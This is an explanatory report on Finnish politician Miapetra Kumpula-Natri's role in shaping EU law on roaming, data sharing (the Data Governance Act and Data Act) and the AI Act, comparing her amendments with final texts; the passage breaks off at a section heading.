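# Miapetra Kumpula-Natri's work on EU data and AI law

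## Who is Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, and what power did she have over EU digital law?

Miapetra Kumpula-Natri is a Finnish engineer and Social Democratic politician who sat in the European Parliament from 2014 to 2024. During her second term, the EU wrote much of its current law on data and artificial intelligence (AI), and she worked on three of the main acts. The Data Governance Act of 2022 covers trusted data sharing and the firms that arrange it. The Data Act of 2023 sets rules on who may use data from connected products and makes it easier to switch cloud providers. The AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk.

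She had more influence over the two data laws than over the AI Act. She negotiated both data laws for her political group, the Progressive Alliance of Socialists and Democrats (S&D), but on the AI Act she worked for a committee that advised on the bill without leading it. In 2026 Technology Industries of Finland, a federation of technology companies that have to follow these laws, appointed her to run its EU and trade policy.

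### Career

According to *Kiusallisia ekstrapäiviä* (2026), an article in Demokraatti, a magazine close to her party, she started out in 2000 as special adviser to Paavo Lipponen, then prime minister. She won a seat in the Finnish Parliament in 2003. A conference biography, Les Rencontres Économiques' *Miapetra KUMPULA-NATRI*, adds that she chaired the Grand Committee, which settles the Finnish Parliament's position on EU bills. She therefore knew EU legislation from a national parliament's side before she went to Brussels.

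When a Finnish MP moves to the European Parliament, the constitution suspends their seat in Finland and a substitute fills it. The Finnish Parliament's official record, *Miapetra Kumpula-Natri*, therefore dates Kumpula-Natri's first spell as an MP from 2003 to April 2015, although she left for Brussels on 1 July 2014. The same rule applied in 2023. Hemmilä (2026) reports in *Arkadianmäen ovi käy ennätystahtiin* that she won a seat that year for Uusimaa, the district around Helsinki, but wanted to finish her European term first. Helena Marttila sat in her place until 16 July 2024.

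Kumpula-Natri did not stand in the European election of June 2024. The article *2024 European Parliament election in Finland* lists her among the sitting members who did not seek re-election. The minutes in the Finnish Parliament's *Uudet edustajat* (2024) fit with this: the Speaker read out the MPs who had won European seats, she was not among them, and Marttila's time as her substitute was over. (The minutes alone would fit a defeat just as well.)

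In Brussels, her main committee was Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE). She was also a vice-chair of AIDA, the special committee that studied AI from 2020 to 2022, and held posts on trade and on relations with the United States. After returning to Helsinki, she became second vice-chair of the Grand Committee and joined the Economic Affairs Committee.

### Who decides what in an EU law

The European Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, must then agree on one text. In the Parliament, a lead committee handles the bill and appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts the Parliament's text and leads its negotiation. Each of the other political groups names a shadow rapporteur to negotiate the bill on its behalf. An opinion committee, which has its own rapporteur and shadows, advises the lead committee and proposes amendments.

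Once the Parliament has a position, its negotiators take it into trilogues, the closed talks in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final text. Parliament and Council then vote on the result. If the law is a regulation, it binds people and firms across the EU without each country having to pass its own version.

A shadow rapporteur has more influence than the title suggests. No group has a majority in the Parliament, so a rapporteur has to make concessions to win votes, and the shadow from a large group is the person to negotiate with. But a shadow reacts to someone else's draft, and a shadow in an opinion committee has even less influence because the lead committee can reject the opinion committee's amendments.

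The Parliament can also write an own-initiative report, a resolution that asks for action but has no legal force. A recent example is the March 2026 resolution on copyright and generative AI, which the German conservative Axel Voss steered through the Parliament. According to Brussels Signal's *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP's report on AI and copyright* (2026), the resolution called on the Commission to introduce stricter transparency requirements, and industry protested loudly even though it was not binding. A rapporteur has more freedom on such a report than on a law, because the Parliament does not have to negotiate the text with national governments. However, the Commission may ignore the report or take from it only what suits its next proposal.

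### The roaming regulation

Kumpula-Natri was rapporteur on one binding digital law, the wholesale roaming regulation of 2017. In 2015 the EU had committed to ending the surcharges that people paid for using their phones in other member states, from 15 June 2017. When a Finn uses a phone in Spain, the Spanish network bills the Finnish operator a wholesale charge. If the Finnish operator can no longer pass this on as a surcharge, it must absorb the loss or raise its prices at home. The EU therefore needed lower caps on wholesale charges. The Council of the EU's *Last step to end roaming fees* (2017) explains that the caps had to be low enough for operators to drop the surcharge without raising domestic prices.

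ITRE, the lead committee, adopted its position in November 2016 by 53 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions, and gave Kumpula-Natri and her team a mandate to negotiate, according to the European Parliament's *End of roaming charges* (2016). The talks ended in a night session on 31 January 2017 with an agreement on wholesale roaming caps, which Agence Europe's *Inter-institutional agreement on wholesale roaming* sets out.

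| Wholesale cap | Commission proposal | ITRE position, November 2016 | Deal, January 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls, per minute | €0.04 | €0.03 | €0.032 |
| Texts, each | €0.01 | €0.01 | €0.01 |
| Data, per gigabyte | €8.50 | €4, falling to €1 | €7.70, falling to €2.50 in 2022 |

The Parliament got most of what it wanted on calls and, in the long run, on data. In the first summer the data cap was less than a fifth of the way from the Commission's figure to the committee's final target, and by 2022 it was four fifths of the way there. Agence Europe reports that Parliament and Council both entered the talks wanting a data cap that fell in steps, and the steps they agreed on kept data expensive in the early years. The new caps were still far below the old ones. DW's *EU ends roaming charges* (2017) put the cut at about 90 per cent, which can only describe data, because Fortune (2017) reports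 that the cap on calls fell from 5 cents to 3.2 and the cap on texts fell by half.

These numbers mattered to travellers because of a separate fair-use rule. Customers with unlimited data at home were to get a roaming allowance worth twice their monthly bill, converted into gigabytes at the wholesale cap. Agence Europe gives the example of a €30 contract in 2018, which would give the customer €60 worth of data, or 10 gigabytes at that year's cap of €6 per gigabyte. The same customer would have had about 7 gigabytes at the Commission's €8.50 and 15 at the committee's opening figure of €4. These figures support Kumpula-Natri's statement, carried by L24, that the deal let consumers use more data abroad than the Commission's proposal would have.

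Much of the outcome was outside her control. The 2015 regulation had already set the date when surcharges would end, and the fair-use rule came from an implementing act of December 2016. The deadline helped her, since no government wanted to be blamed for missing it, but it also limited how long the Parliament could hold out. Governments also disagreed about the caps. Countries that depended on tourism wanted high ones, while northern countries, where unlimited data plans were common, wanted low ones. The Council gave up a clause, encouraged by Spain, that would have let operators exceed the caps if they could not break even. The Commission took on a duty to review the caps every two years. The deal was still provisional when the member states' ambassadors endorsed it on 8 February, because both Parliament and Council had to adopt the text before it could become law.

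"Goodbye roaming," Kumpula-Natri tweeted. But a statement on EUbusiness (2017) called the caps on what operators could charge each other for data much too high, because some operators already sold data to their own customers at €1 or €2 per gigabyte. A small operator that had to pay the full €7.70 abroad would lose money on every such customer who travelled. An EU official told Agence Europe that operators generally charged each other 40 to 70 per cent less than the cap. This only partly answers the complaint, because the discounted price was still roughly €2.30 to €4.60 per gigabyte in 2017, above those retail prices, and the critic had argued that small operators could not get the discount.

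### Her digital files

Kumpula-Natri's work ranged from tyre labels to deforestation, according to two lists on Parltrack, a website that compiles the Parliament's records: *14 Shadow reports of Miapetra KUMPULA-NATRI* and *11 Shadow opinions of Miapetra KUMPULA-NATRI*. The table covers only the main digital files.

| File | Her role | Years | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale roaming regulation | Rapporteur | 2016–2017 | Binding regulation |
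| European strategy for data | Rapporteur | 2020–2021 | None: own-initiative report |
| Digital single market and AI for consumers | Shadow rapporteur for an opinion | 2020–2021 | None: opinion on an own-initiative report |
| AIDA's final report on AI | Vice-chair of the committee | 2020–2022 | None: own-initiative report |
| Data Governance Act | S&D shadow rapporteur | 2020–2022 | Binding: Regulation (EU) 2022/868 |
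| Data Act | S&D shadow rapporteur | 2022–2023 | Binding: Regulation (EU) 2023/2854 |
| AI Act | S&D shadow rapporteur for ITRE's opinion | 2021–2022 | The opinion was advisory; the Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding |

On data and AI, Kumpula-Natri drafted only texts that had no legal force, and she negotiated over other people's drafts of the binding ones. The data strategy report is the best guide to what she would have written into law, but her negotiating could change legal obligations only through the two data laws.

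Axel Voss was the rapporteur for AIDA's report, and Kumpula-Natri often acted jointly with other members. For instance, the first amendment in the European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021) carries her name and those of four S&D colleagues, so it is better evidence of what she was willing to sign than of which ideas were her own.

Kumpula-Natri had a smaller part in the AI Act than event biographies tend to suggest. MyData's *Miapetra Kumpula-Natri*, written for a 2022 conference, says she represented her group on both the Data Governance Act and "the world's first AI Act", which is right about the Data Governance Act but overstates her role in the AI Act. Parltrack's *Activities of Miapetra KUMPULA-NATRI related to 2021/0106(COD)* records her as shadow rapporteur for the ITRE opinion, whose rapporteur was Eva Maydell, and lists 113 amendments and one plenary speech. The internal market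 and civil liberties committees led on the AI Act (IEU Monitoring, 2022). Another S&D member, the Italian Brando Benifei, was one of their two co-rapporteurs and represented the group at the centre of the negotiation.

She did represent S&D in ITRE, so the biography is imprecise rather than false, but a reader would wrongly take it to mean that she negotiated the Act for her group. ITRE's draft opinion (European Parliament, 2022) dealt mainly with matters in that committee's field, such as support for small firms and standards for accuracy and cybersecurity. The biography from Les Rencontres Économiques (2024) is accurate. It calls her the group's key negotiator on the two data laws and makes no such claim for the AI Act. She has also described her role modestly, saying in the minutes of the Finnish Parliament (2025) that she had time to take part in making the regulation.

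### The move to Technology Industries of Finland

On 22 June 2026 Kumpula-Natri asked the Finnish Parliament to release her from her seat so that she could join the federation Technology Industries of Finland on 1 October as its director for EU and trade policy and exports. In the federation's announcement, *Miapetra Kumpula-Natri appointed Director responsible for EU and trade policy and exports*, she called the move a natural continuation of her work and a chance to contribute "in a very concrete way" to Finland's growth, exports and industrial renewal. The chief executive, Taina Susiluoto, said that the federation's members export 90 per cent of what they make, that the EU makes more and more of the decisions affecting their markets, and that the federation wanted someone in its leadership to be responsible for "advocacy in EU and trade policy". The headline of Demokraatti's *Yllätys*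 (2026) called it a surprise that a Social Democratic MP was becoming an employers' boss.

Under the constitution, a Finnish MP who wants to resign needs a release from Parliament, which may grant it if it finds the reason acceptable. In her letter, *Vapautuspyyntö edustajantoimesta*, Kumpula-Natri (2026) argued that the post mattered to the country because the federation's 1,800 member companies have 335,000 employees and account for more than half of Finland's exports.

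Precedent favoured her release. In an official memo, *Kansanedustajan mahdollisuus saada vapautus edustajantoimesta*, Linna (2026) counts 71 MPs whom Parliament had released for new posts since 1979 and only two refusals, neither involving a new job. Linna names leading positions in interest organisations as the private-sector work most likely to qualify, but also warns that Parliament should accept only reasons that leave little room for pressure or enticement. These two pieces of guidance are in tension, because a senior job with a lobby group is an obvious enticement for a sitting legislator.

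Her request was also the 20th of the parliamentary term, the most since the war years, according to Hemmilä, who adds that nobody had asked twice in one term before. (Saying she asked twice treats her 2023 suspension, which the constitution provides for, like a resignation.) The Speaker's Council, which advises Parliament on such requests, asked her for more information about the job and obtained an opinion from a constitutional expert. One possible reason is that earlier MPs who left for business lobbies had mostly become chief executives, while she would be one director in a management team. The Speaker, Jussi Halla-aho, explained in Demokraatti's *Halla-aho* (2026) that the bar for leaving had sunk too low and the Council wanted to raise it.

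The Council backed her release unanimously on 2 September, a day before the plenary was due to decide. Halla-aho said that her case was not among the most questionable and that the term being nearly over counted in her favour. Kumpula-Natri told Demokraatti that the wait had meant some awkward extra days but changed nothing in practice.

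## What did she want from EU data law, and how much of it became law?

Kumpula-Natri wanted small companies, public bodies and ordinary people to be able to use data that a few large firms controlled. Most of what she wanted is now law in some form, largely because the Commission had already planned to legislate for it. Amendments under her name that went further than the Commission's proposals were less likely to become law.

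When Parliament adopted her report on the European strategy for data in March 2021, she said that only "the biggest players and tech giants" could fully profit from data and AI (S&D Group, *We have a Data Strategy that works for the people, say S&Ds*). European industry was producing more and more data, and she did not want to leave that data "in the hands of a few".

### The 2021 article and the data strategy report

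A few weeks later, in *Building a European data strategy*, an article for The Parliament Magazine, Kumpula-Natri (2021) named three pillars. The first was trust, so that small firms and public bodies would share more data. The second was skills, meaning basic digital literacy and more software engineers. The third was infrastructure fast and large enough to handle the data. She quoted a Commission estimate that the EU's data economy would be worth €829 billion by 2025, having grown from 2 to 6 per cent of GDP in seven years.

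Legislation suits the first pillar best, since skills and infrastructure mostly need money and time. It can also change how the cloud market works, which she discussed in much of the article. Non-European hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, dominated the market. She opposed banning them because the EU would then fall even further behind. She wanted customers to be able to move their data easily to another provider. She also expected more computing to happen on or near the devices that produce the data, and thought the market might look quite different in ten years.

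ITRE adopted her report on 24 February 2021 and the full Parliament adopted it on 25 March. Because it was an own-initiative report, Parliament could use it only to make requests. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Une stratégie européenne pour les données* (2021), Parliament asked the Commission to propose a data act that would make data flow more freely and fairly between businesses and between public bodies. It supported common European data spaces, in which organisations share data under the same rules and technical standards. It also wanted cloud providers to be required to disclose where they store data, and to have no access to customers' stored data without a separate agreement.

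The report also addressed mixed data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers data about identifiable people. If a factory's machine records also show which worker was on shift, and nobody can separate the two, the GDPR covers the whole set. Firms leave a lot of data unused for this reason. The report called for guidance on using such sets lawfully, but not for a looser GDPR. The European Parliament's *European strategy for data* explains that Parliament wanted to limit free sharing to non-personal data and irreversibly anonymised data.

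According to Parltrack's *Activities of Miapetra KUMPULA-NATRI related to 2020/2217(INI)*, her draft went beyond calling for more data sharing and said that access "should be compulsory" in some cases, such as where one business is systematically weaker than another. The reason given in an amendment under her name was that small firms lack the bargaining power or expertise to get adequate access by contract. Another amendment called on the Commission to define when private firms should have to share data with the public sector. Both ideas later became central to the Data Act.

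Her report did not start either law, though. The Commission had proposed the Data Governance Act in November 2020, four months before the plenary vote. In her statement on the day of the vote, she asked the Commission to present the Data Act "as promised". The report gave the Commission evidence that Parliament would support the Data Act.

Eva Maydell negotiated the report for the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group that is Parliament's largest, and presented it differently from Kumpula-Natri. In the EPP Group's *Tap into the data gold mine* (2021), she talked about helping small firms understand the value of data they already had, with public and private money for going digital. Her group also wanted larger global data flows. Kumpula-Natri was more concerned with who controlled the data. A non-binding report could include both views, but a law would have to settle what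 a manufacturer could refuse to hand over.

### The Data Governance Act

The Data Governance Act does not force any company to share data. It tries to make voluntary sharing safer by regulating data intermediaries, firms that connect those who have data with those who want it. Suppose a factory is willing to sell records of how its machines wear out to a maker of spare parts, but fears that the firm running the exchange will exploit the records itself. Under the Act:

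1. The intermediary notifies a national authority before it starts, and runs the service through a company separate from its other businesses.
2. The factory decides who may have the records and on what terms.
3. The intermediary passes the records to the buyer. It may charge for this, but it may not use the records for its own purposes or give better terms to customers who buy its other services.

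The S&D Group set out Kumpula-Natri's aims as its negotiator in *S&Ds on Data Governance Act*, published after ITRE's vote in July 2021. The group wanted data spaces that firms of all sizes could use, a solid legal framework for intermediaries, and protection of people's rights in and outside the workplace. She herself stressed that the Act must not conflict with the GDPR.

She got that last point, as the final regulation gives data protection law priority in any conflict. The Act is looser on interoperability, the ability of different systems to exchange and use data. An amendment to her 2021 report proposed minimum criteria for all intermediaries, but the Act requires them to take "appropriate measures" to work with one another, for instance by using open standards common in their sector.

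### What the Data Act lets a farmer do

The Data Act creates a duty to share. Take a farmer whose tractor records engine temperature, fuel use and fault codes and sends them to the manufacturer. Without a right of access, the farmer sees only what the manufacturer chooses to show. An independent mechanic who cannot read the fault codes cannot compete with the manufacturer's own dealer for the repair. The Act changes this as follows:

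1. The farmer asks the manufacturer for the data. A farmer who rents or leases the tractor has the same right.
2. The manufacturer provides the data free of charge in a format that a computer can read, and in real time where that is relevant and technically feasible.
3. The farmer can tell the manufacturer to send the data straight to the mechanic. The manufacturer may charge the mechanic for this, but not the farmer. If the mechanic has a small or medium-sized firm, the charge may not exceed the cost of providing the data.
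4. The mechanic may use the data only for purposes agreed with the farmer, and may not use it to develop a competing tractor.

The right covers what the sensors record and the information needed to interpret it, but not conclusions the manufacturer draws from its own analysis of the data. The farmer also cannot use the Act to send data to companies the EU has designated as gatekeepers, such as Google and Amazon. This exclusion addresses Kumpula-Natri's 2021 complaint quite directly, but it was already in the Commission's proposal.

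### Negotiating the Data Act

Pilar del Castillo, a Spanish member of the EPP, was the rapporteur for the Data Act, and Kumpula-Natri was the S&D shadow rapporteur. Mangin reports in *Interoperability and ending monopolies at heart of S&D priorities for Data Act* that Kumpula-Natri told a committee meeting in March 2022 that her group's priorities included interoperability and an end to monopolies in cloud services. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, replied that the Data Act was the missing piece and would help to break monopolies on data, together with the EU's new laws on digital markets and services.

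Kumpula-Natri had little power to get what she wanted on the cloud, because the internal market committee had exclusive competence over that chapter. Adam Bielan, that committee's rapporteur, pointed this out in the plenary debate, recorded in the European Parliament's *Duomenų aktas (diskusijos)* (2023). He thought his committee had found efficient solutions, but the German Green Alexandra Geese thought it had wrecked the Commission's ambitious attempt to open up the market.

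ITRE adopted its report on the Data Act on 9 February 2023 by 59 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to Mangin in *Pilar del Castillo Vera's report on 'Data Act' adopted in European Parliament*. The plenary adopted Parliament's negotiating position on 14 March and approved the final text on 9 November.

In the March debate, Kumpula-Natri called the day historic because Parliament was creating a new right. People and firms that bought or rented a connected product would no longer be just a source of data for someone else. She said farmers she had met were already thinking about how to use the data from their own farms, and that better access to data would create repair jobs and reduce waste. She also expected the law to have influence abroad through the "Brussels effect", in which firms and governments in other countries adopt EU rules. She saw the single market as the source of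 this effect and wanted to use it while the global data market was still taking shape.

In *Data sharing will be more secure and consumer-friendly, thanks to the S&Ds*, Kumpula-Natri's S&D Group took credit for measures including free access for consumers and the use of private data by public bodies in emergencies. Kumpula-Natri said she had also included provisions for non-emergencies in which a public body needs data for a specific task set by law.

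The Commission's original proposal already contained versions of all three. The amendments collected in Parltrack's *Activities of Miapetra KUMPULA-NATRI related to 2022/0047(COD)* preserve its wording, which includes free access on request and public access for a "specific task in the public interest". She did not introduce these provisions, but she may well have had to defend them against members who wanted to remove or narrow them, which would be a real achievement.

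### Five amendments and the final law

Parltrack lists 219 amendments to the Data Act under her name, and they are not all consistent. One would have deleted the exemption for small manufacturers, while another would have kept it for data sharing between businesses. The table compares five amendments on her main themes with the Commission's proposal and the final regulation.

| Issue | Commission proposal, 2022 | Amendment under her name | Final Data Act, 2023 |
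|---|---|---|---|
| Free access | Free when the user requests data; no mention of cost for data available directly from the product | Free in both cases, in a machine-readable format | Free in both cases, in a machine-readable format |
| Trade secrets | Disclosure only with measures to keep them confidential | The manufacturer must prove that a trade secret exists | The manufacturer must identify its trade secrets, and may refuse access in exceptional cases |
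| Charges to other firms | Reasonable; limited to cost if the recipient is a small or medium-sized firm | Limited to cost for every recipient | Reasonable, with a margin allowed; limited to cost for small and medium-sized firms and non-profit research bodies |
| Access for public bodies | Only for an exceptional need | For an exceptional need or a "legitimate public interest" | Only for an exceptional need |
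| Fees for switching cloud provider | None after three years | None for consumers from the start | None for anyone from 12 January 2027 |

Only the amendment on free access became law largely intact. Without it, a manufacturer might have built a product that gave users direct access and then charged them for it. The trade secrets amendment partly succeeded, and on the other three issues the final text stayed close to the Commission's proposal. Five of 219 amendments are too few to establish a success rate, but they fit the broader pattern that she secured the right of access with more limits than she wanted.

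She did not always ask for stricter rules on business. The Commission proposed letting cloud customers end a contract with at most 30 days' notice. An amendment under her name raised the maximum to 60 days, which suited the providers, and the final limit is two months.

Credit for the ideas that became law is also hard to assign. She proposed in one amendment that each country with several enforcement authorities choose one to coordinate them, and the final Act requires a "data coordinator". But Ibán García del Blanco, who wrote the legal affairs committee's opinion, told the plenary that his committee had introduced the role.

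### Trade secrets, cost and public access

Manufacturers objected that a competitor could use a customer's right of access to learn how a product worked. ITRE responded with stricter safeguards for trade secrets, but Geert Bourgeois, a Belgian conservative, still saw too little legal certainty for companies. By contrast, Damian Boeselager, a German Green, said Parliament had given manufacturers so many excuses, from trade secrets to security settings, that the law could become "a data suppression act".

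The final text is meant to satisfy both. A manufacturer can insist on confidentiality measures and withhold the data if the user does not agree to them or breaks them. To refuse outright, it must show that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage despite those measures, give its reasons in writing and notify the authority. The burden of proof falls on the manufacturer, as the amendment under Kumpula-Natri's name had proposed. But the rule may still favour the manufacturer in practice, because a farmer with a broken tractor at harvest time cannot wait for an authority to review a refusal. Boeselager's worry would come true if authorities were slow to act.

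A second objection, from Marie Dauchy of the far-right ID group, was that the text had nothing on the cost of access to certain data. That was too strong, since the proposal let manufacturers charge the firms that received data and exempted small manufacturers from the duty to share. The dispute was over how much manufacturers could charge. If Kumpula-Natri's cap had applied to every recipient, a manufacturer could have recovered the cost of sending data to a large competitor in the repair market, but nothing towards the cost of the sensors that produced it. The final Act allows a margin so that manufacturers still have a reason to invest.

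Her own group disagreed over public bodies' access to business data. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian Social Democrat, told the plenary that businesses would have to share much more with governments than she would have liked. Bourgeois wanted very strict limits. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Act, thought Parliament had been too restrictive in limiting public bodies to non-personal data, which would make it much harder for them to respond to a crisis.

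The final Act followed Breton's position on emergencies, in which a public body may request personal data if other data is not enough. Outside emergencies, it can request only non-personal data, for a specific task set by law, and only after trying every other way to get it. Small firms are exempt from those requests. These conditions are far narrower than the "legitimate public interest" in the amendment. Her amendments to the recitals, which explain the law, had suggested uses such as traffic, affordable housing and city planning.

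### The digital omnibus

The Data Governance Act has applied since September 2023 and most of the Data Act since 12 September 2025. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing both in the digital omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission presented the package as a way to save €5 billion by 2029.

The data part would repeal the Data Governance Act and move a lighter version of it into the Data Act. Intermediaries, which now have to notify an authority, could choose whether to register. The Commission also proposed to limit public bodies' access to private data to public emergencies, which would remove the provision that Kumpula-Natri had singled out as her own contribution. The risk that trade secrets might leak to countries with weaker protection would give manufacturers another reason to refuse access. The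 farmer would keep the basic right to the tractor's data.

The package also reopens the GDPR, which she had wanted the data laws to leave alone. The Commission proposed to change the definition of personal data so that the GDPR would no longer cover some pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name. The governments rejected the new definition in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want separate standards for pseudonymisation instead. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

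In Parliament, ITRE shares the lead with the civil liberties committee. Members tabled amendments to the two committees' joint report over the summer, according to ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Ανοιχτές άδειες και αποκλειστικές συμφωνίες* (2026), an article from a Greek organisation for open technologies. Rudl reported in October that Parliament expected to have a position in February 2027, after which trilogues could begin. That date now looks doubtful. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 article from the Swedish business federation, reports that Parliament has paused its negotiations because of a split within the EPP. Nordic business organisations are pressing for seven amendments to extend the simplification.

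Until Parliament and Council agree, both laws continue to apply as they stand. Since 12 September 2026, manufacturers have had to design new connected products so that users can access the data, directly where relevant and feasible. The ban on fees for switching cloud providers will take effect on 12 January 2027, before trilogues on the omnibus can start.

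## What did she propose and say about regulating AI?

Kumpula-Natri wanted AI rules to depend on how a system affects people, and she thought such rules would help bring more AI into use. In the European Parliament, she signed amendments that would have given workers and people affected by automated decisions more protection than the Commission had proposed. The AI Act included narrower versions of some of these ideas. In Helsinki in 2025, she argued that Finland was about to spend too little on enforcement.

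### The special committee on AI

According to the European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work*, the 33-member AIDA committee had a mandate to analyse how AI would affect the EU economy, from skills and jobs to health and defence. It elected the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache as chair and Kumpula-Natri as first vice-chair at its first meeting in September 2020. Tudorache wanted the committee to "look beyond regulation" and work on a longer-term plan for AI in Europe.

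Axel Voss drafted the committee's conclusions, and other members, including vice-chairs, shaped them mainly through amendments. Kumpula-Natri co-signed an amendment to paragraph 104 of his draft that called for a properly resourced mechanism to supervise enforcement. She made much the same demand in Finland in 2025.

Parliament adopted the AIDA report on 3 May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. The Commission had proposed the AI Act a year earlier, so the report came too late to prompt the law. Its main use was to prepare the members who would negotiate it. Tudorache, who became co-rapporteur for the Act, told the plenary in June 2023 that AIDA had left lawmakers better prepared. The record of that debate is the European Parliament's *An Gníomh um an Intleacht Shaorga (díospóireacht)* (2023). Margrethe Vestager agreed, and said that preparation had helped Parliament find a compromise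 on 3,300 amendments. (Neither was a neutral judge, since Tudorache had chaired the committee and Vestager was defending the Commission's bill.)

### How the AI Act sorts AI systems

The Act sets stricter requirements for uses that could do more harm:

- It bans a few practices outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment.
- It sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI that serves as a safety component in certain products and AI for listed uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring.
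- It requires disclosure when people talk to a chatbot or see a deepfake.
- It leaves most other systems almost free of new duties.

Software that ranks job applicants, for example, is normally high-risk. The company that sells it must assess the risks, check the training data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that a person can oversee it. The employer must assign a competent person to oversee it, and must tell applicants that the system is being used to help decide. Parliament and Council added separate rules for general-purpose models, which are hard to classify by use because they can do many different tasks.

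### The 113 amendments

Parltrack lists 113 amendments to the AI Act under Kumpula-Natri's name, all dated 31 March 2022. They make up about a fifth of the 537 that ITRE members tabled to Eva Maydell's draft opinion.

The European Parliament's *Amendments 127* (2022) shows who signed the amendments. Kumpula-Natri tabled many on behalf of the S&D Group, as its shadow rapporteur in the committee. Many others came from a team of up to eight S&D members, with Lina Gálvez Muñoz of Spain listed first. The amendments Kumpula-Natri tabled for the group are the better guide to what she was negotiating for, although they too had to represent more than her own opinion.

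| Theme | Amendment, March 2022 | Signed by | Final AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | A "machine-based system" with varying levels of autonomy | Kumpula-Natri for S&D | The same core, but the system must also infer how to produce its output |
| General-purpose AI | A customisable application with functions such as translation or speech recognition | Kumpula-Natri for S&D | Separate definitions of general-purpose models and systems, with duties for those who provide the models |
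| Stricter national rules | Allowed where there are significant risks to fundamental rights | Kumpula-Natri for S&D | Allowed to protect workers and to restrict remote biometric identification |
| Environmental cost | AI systems should use less energy and fewer resources | Kumpula-Natri for S&D | Providers of general-purpose models document energy use; voluntary codes cover other systems |
| Ethical principles | Apply to all AI systems, through mandatory codes of conduct | Gálvez Muñoz, Kumpula-Natri and six others | Principles appear in the recitals; codes are voluntary |
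| AI literacy | Governments, developers and deployers should promote it throughout society | Gálvez Muñoz, Kumpula-Natri and six others | Providers and deployers must take measures to make their own staff AI-literate |
| Workers | Unions should receive information and have access to documentation | Gálvez Muñoz, Kumpula-Natri and six others | Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system |

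Only the top three amendments in the table would have changed the articles, which create legal duties. The other four would have changed recitals, which are not legally binding on their own. A recital about access for trade unions would therefore have supported a union's case for seeing an employer's documents, but would not have given it an enforceable right to see them.

The closest match in wording is in the definition of AI literacy. The amendment described it as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that let people make informed use of AI and become aware of its opportunities and risks. The Act's definition uses the same three nouns and follows the rest almost word for word. This is good evidence that the text came from S&D members, but it does not show which of the eight wrote it.

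The environmental amendment and the ethical one are harder to reconcile. Speaking for her group, Kumpula-Natri asked for AI with a "large handprint but small footprint", meaning it should help others cut emissions while using little energy itself. To encourage investment in such tools, she wanted predictable and proportionate rules for low-risk industrial systems. The ethical principles she signed with Gálvez Muñoz would have made codes of conduct mandatory for those same systems. The final Act made the codes voluntary, as industry had wanted.

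### What counts as AI

The definition of AI mattered because it determined which software the law covered. The Commission had proposed to define AI as software built with techniques on a list it could update. The list included ordinary statistical techniques, so the law might have covered simple programs that nobody thinks of as AI. Kumpula-Natri's amendment dropped the list from the definition. A companion amendment excluded tools that only do elementary arithmetic or describe data.

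Her phrase "machine-based system" comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A group of liberal members proposed the OECD definition in the same document, as did two of her S&D colleagues. Tudorache told the plenary in 2023 that Parliament had aligned its text with the OECD's so that democracies would have a common vocabulary.

Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish member of the EPP, proposed a narrower definition of AI. It would cover only systems that infer how to reach their objectives, leaving out what she called "normal programming". The final Act also requires inference, which is close to what she wanted. But the requirement more likely came from the OECD, which had added inference to its own definition by then.

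Kumpula-Natri and her fellow Finn Virkkunen disagreed more sharply about general-purpose AI. Kumpula-Natri's amendment defined it using almost the same list of functions as a Council draft of November 2021. Her amendment came eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Virkkunen proposed that general-purpose systems should not count as having an intended purpose. Because the high-risk rules depend largely on a system's intended purpose, this would have exempted developers of general-purpose systems from those rules unless they sold the system for a high-risk use.

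Another amendment under Kumpula-Natri's name took the opposite approach. It would have required developers of general-purpose systems, including open-source ones, to give companies building high-risk tools on them the information needed to comply with the law. For example, a small company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's system must meet the high-risk requirements, but only the original developer knows how the underlying system works and where it fails. The final Act includes a similar duty but exempts open-source models unless they pose "systemic risk".

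### Workers and people affected by decisions

S&D members wanted strict conditions on AI at work, but not a ban. Elena Kountoura, a Greek member of the Left group, proposed to prohibit AI in hiring, promotion and dismissal. Gálvez Muñoz, Kumpula-Natri and their colleagues accepted the Commission's classification of these uses as high-risk and asked for more transparency, human oversight and information for unions. Kumpula-Natri also proposed on behalf of S&D that the Act leave national labour law and practice untouched and that the EU consider a separate directive on AI in the workplace. In the Nordic countries, unions and employers settle many working conditions by collective agreement, so an EU law that overrode those agreements would have been a serious problem for a Finnish Social Democrat.

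Other amendments under her name would have given individuals new rights, and the final Act includes limited versions of some of them. A person who loses out because of a high-risk system can ask for an explanation of its role in the decision. Anyone can complain to a supervisory authority, though the Act omits the amendment's six-month deadline for a response. It also omits the proposed right to compensation from the organisation using the system.

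The same thing happened to an amendment that would have made every organisation using a listed high-risk system assess its effects on fundamental rights and publish the results. Parliament backed a broad duty to do such assessments in 2023. In the final Act, the duty falls mainly on public bodies and private firms that provide public services, and on banks and insurers for certain uses, so an ordinary private employer can use the hiring software without doing an assessment.

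One amendment, which failed completely, would have required providers to treat a system as high-risk if its status was uncertain and it could harm health, safety or fundamental rights. The final Act instead lets providers argue that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, provided they document their reasons and register the system. The amendment would have been safer, because a company that stands to save money by reaching that conclusion is a poor judge of it. But it would also have penalised small firms that could not afford legal advice.

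### Help for developers

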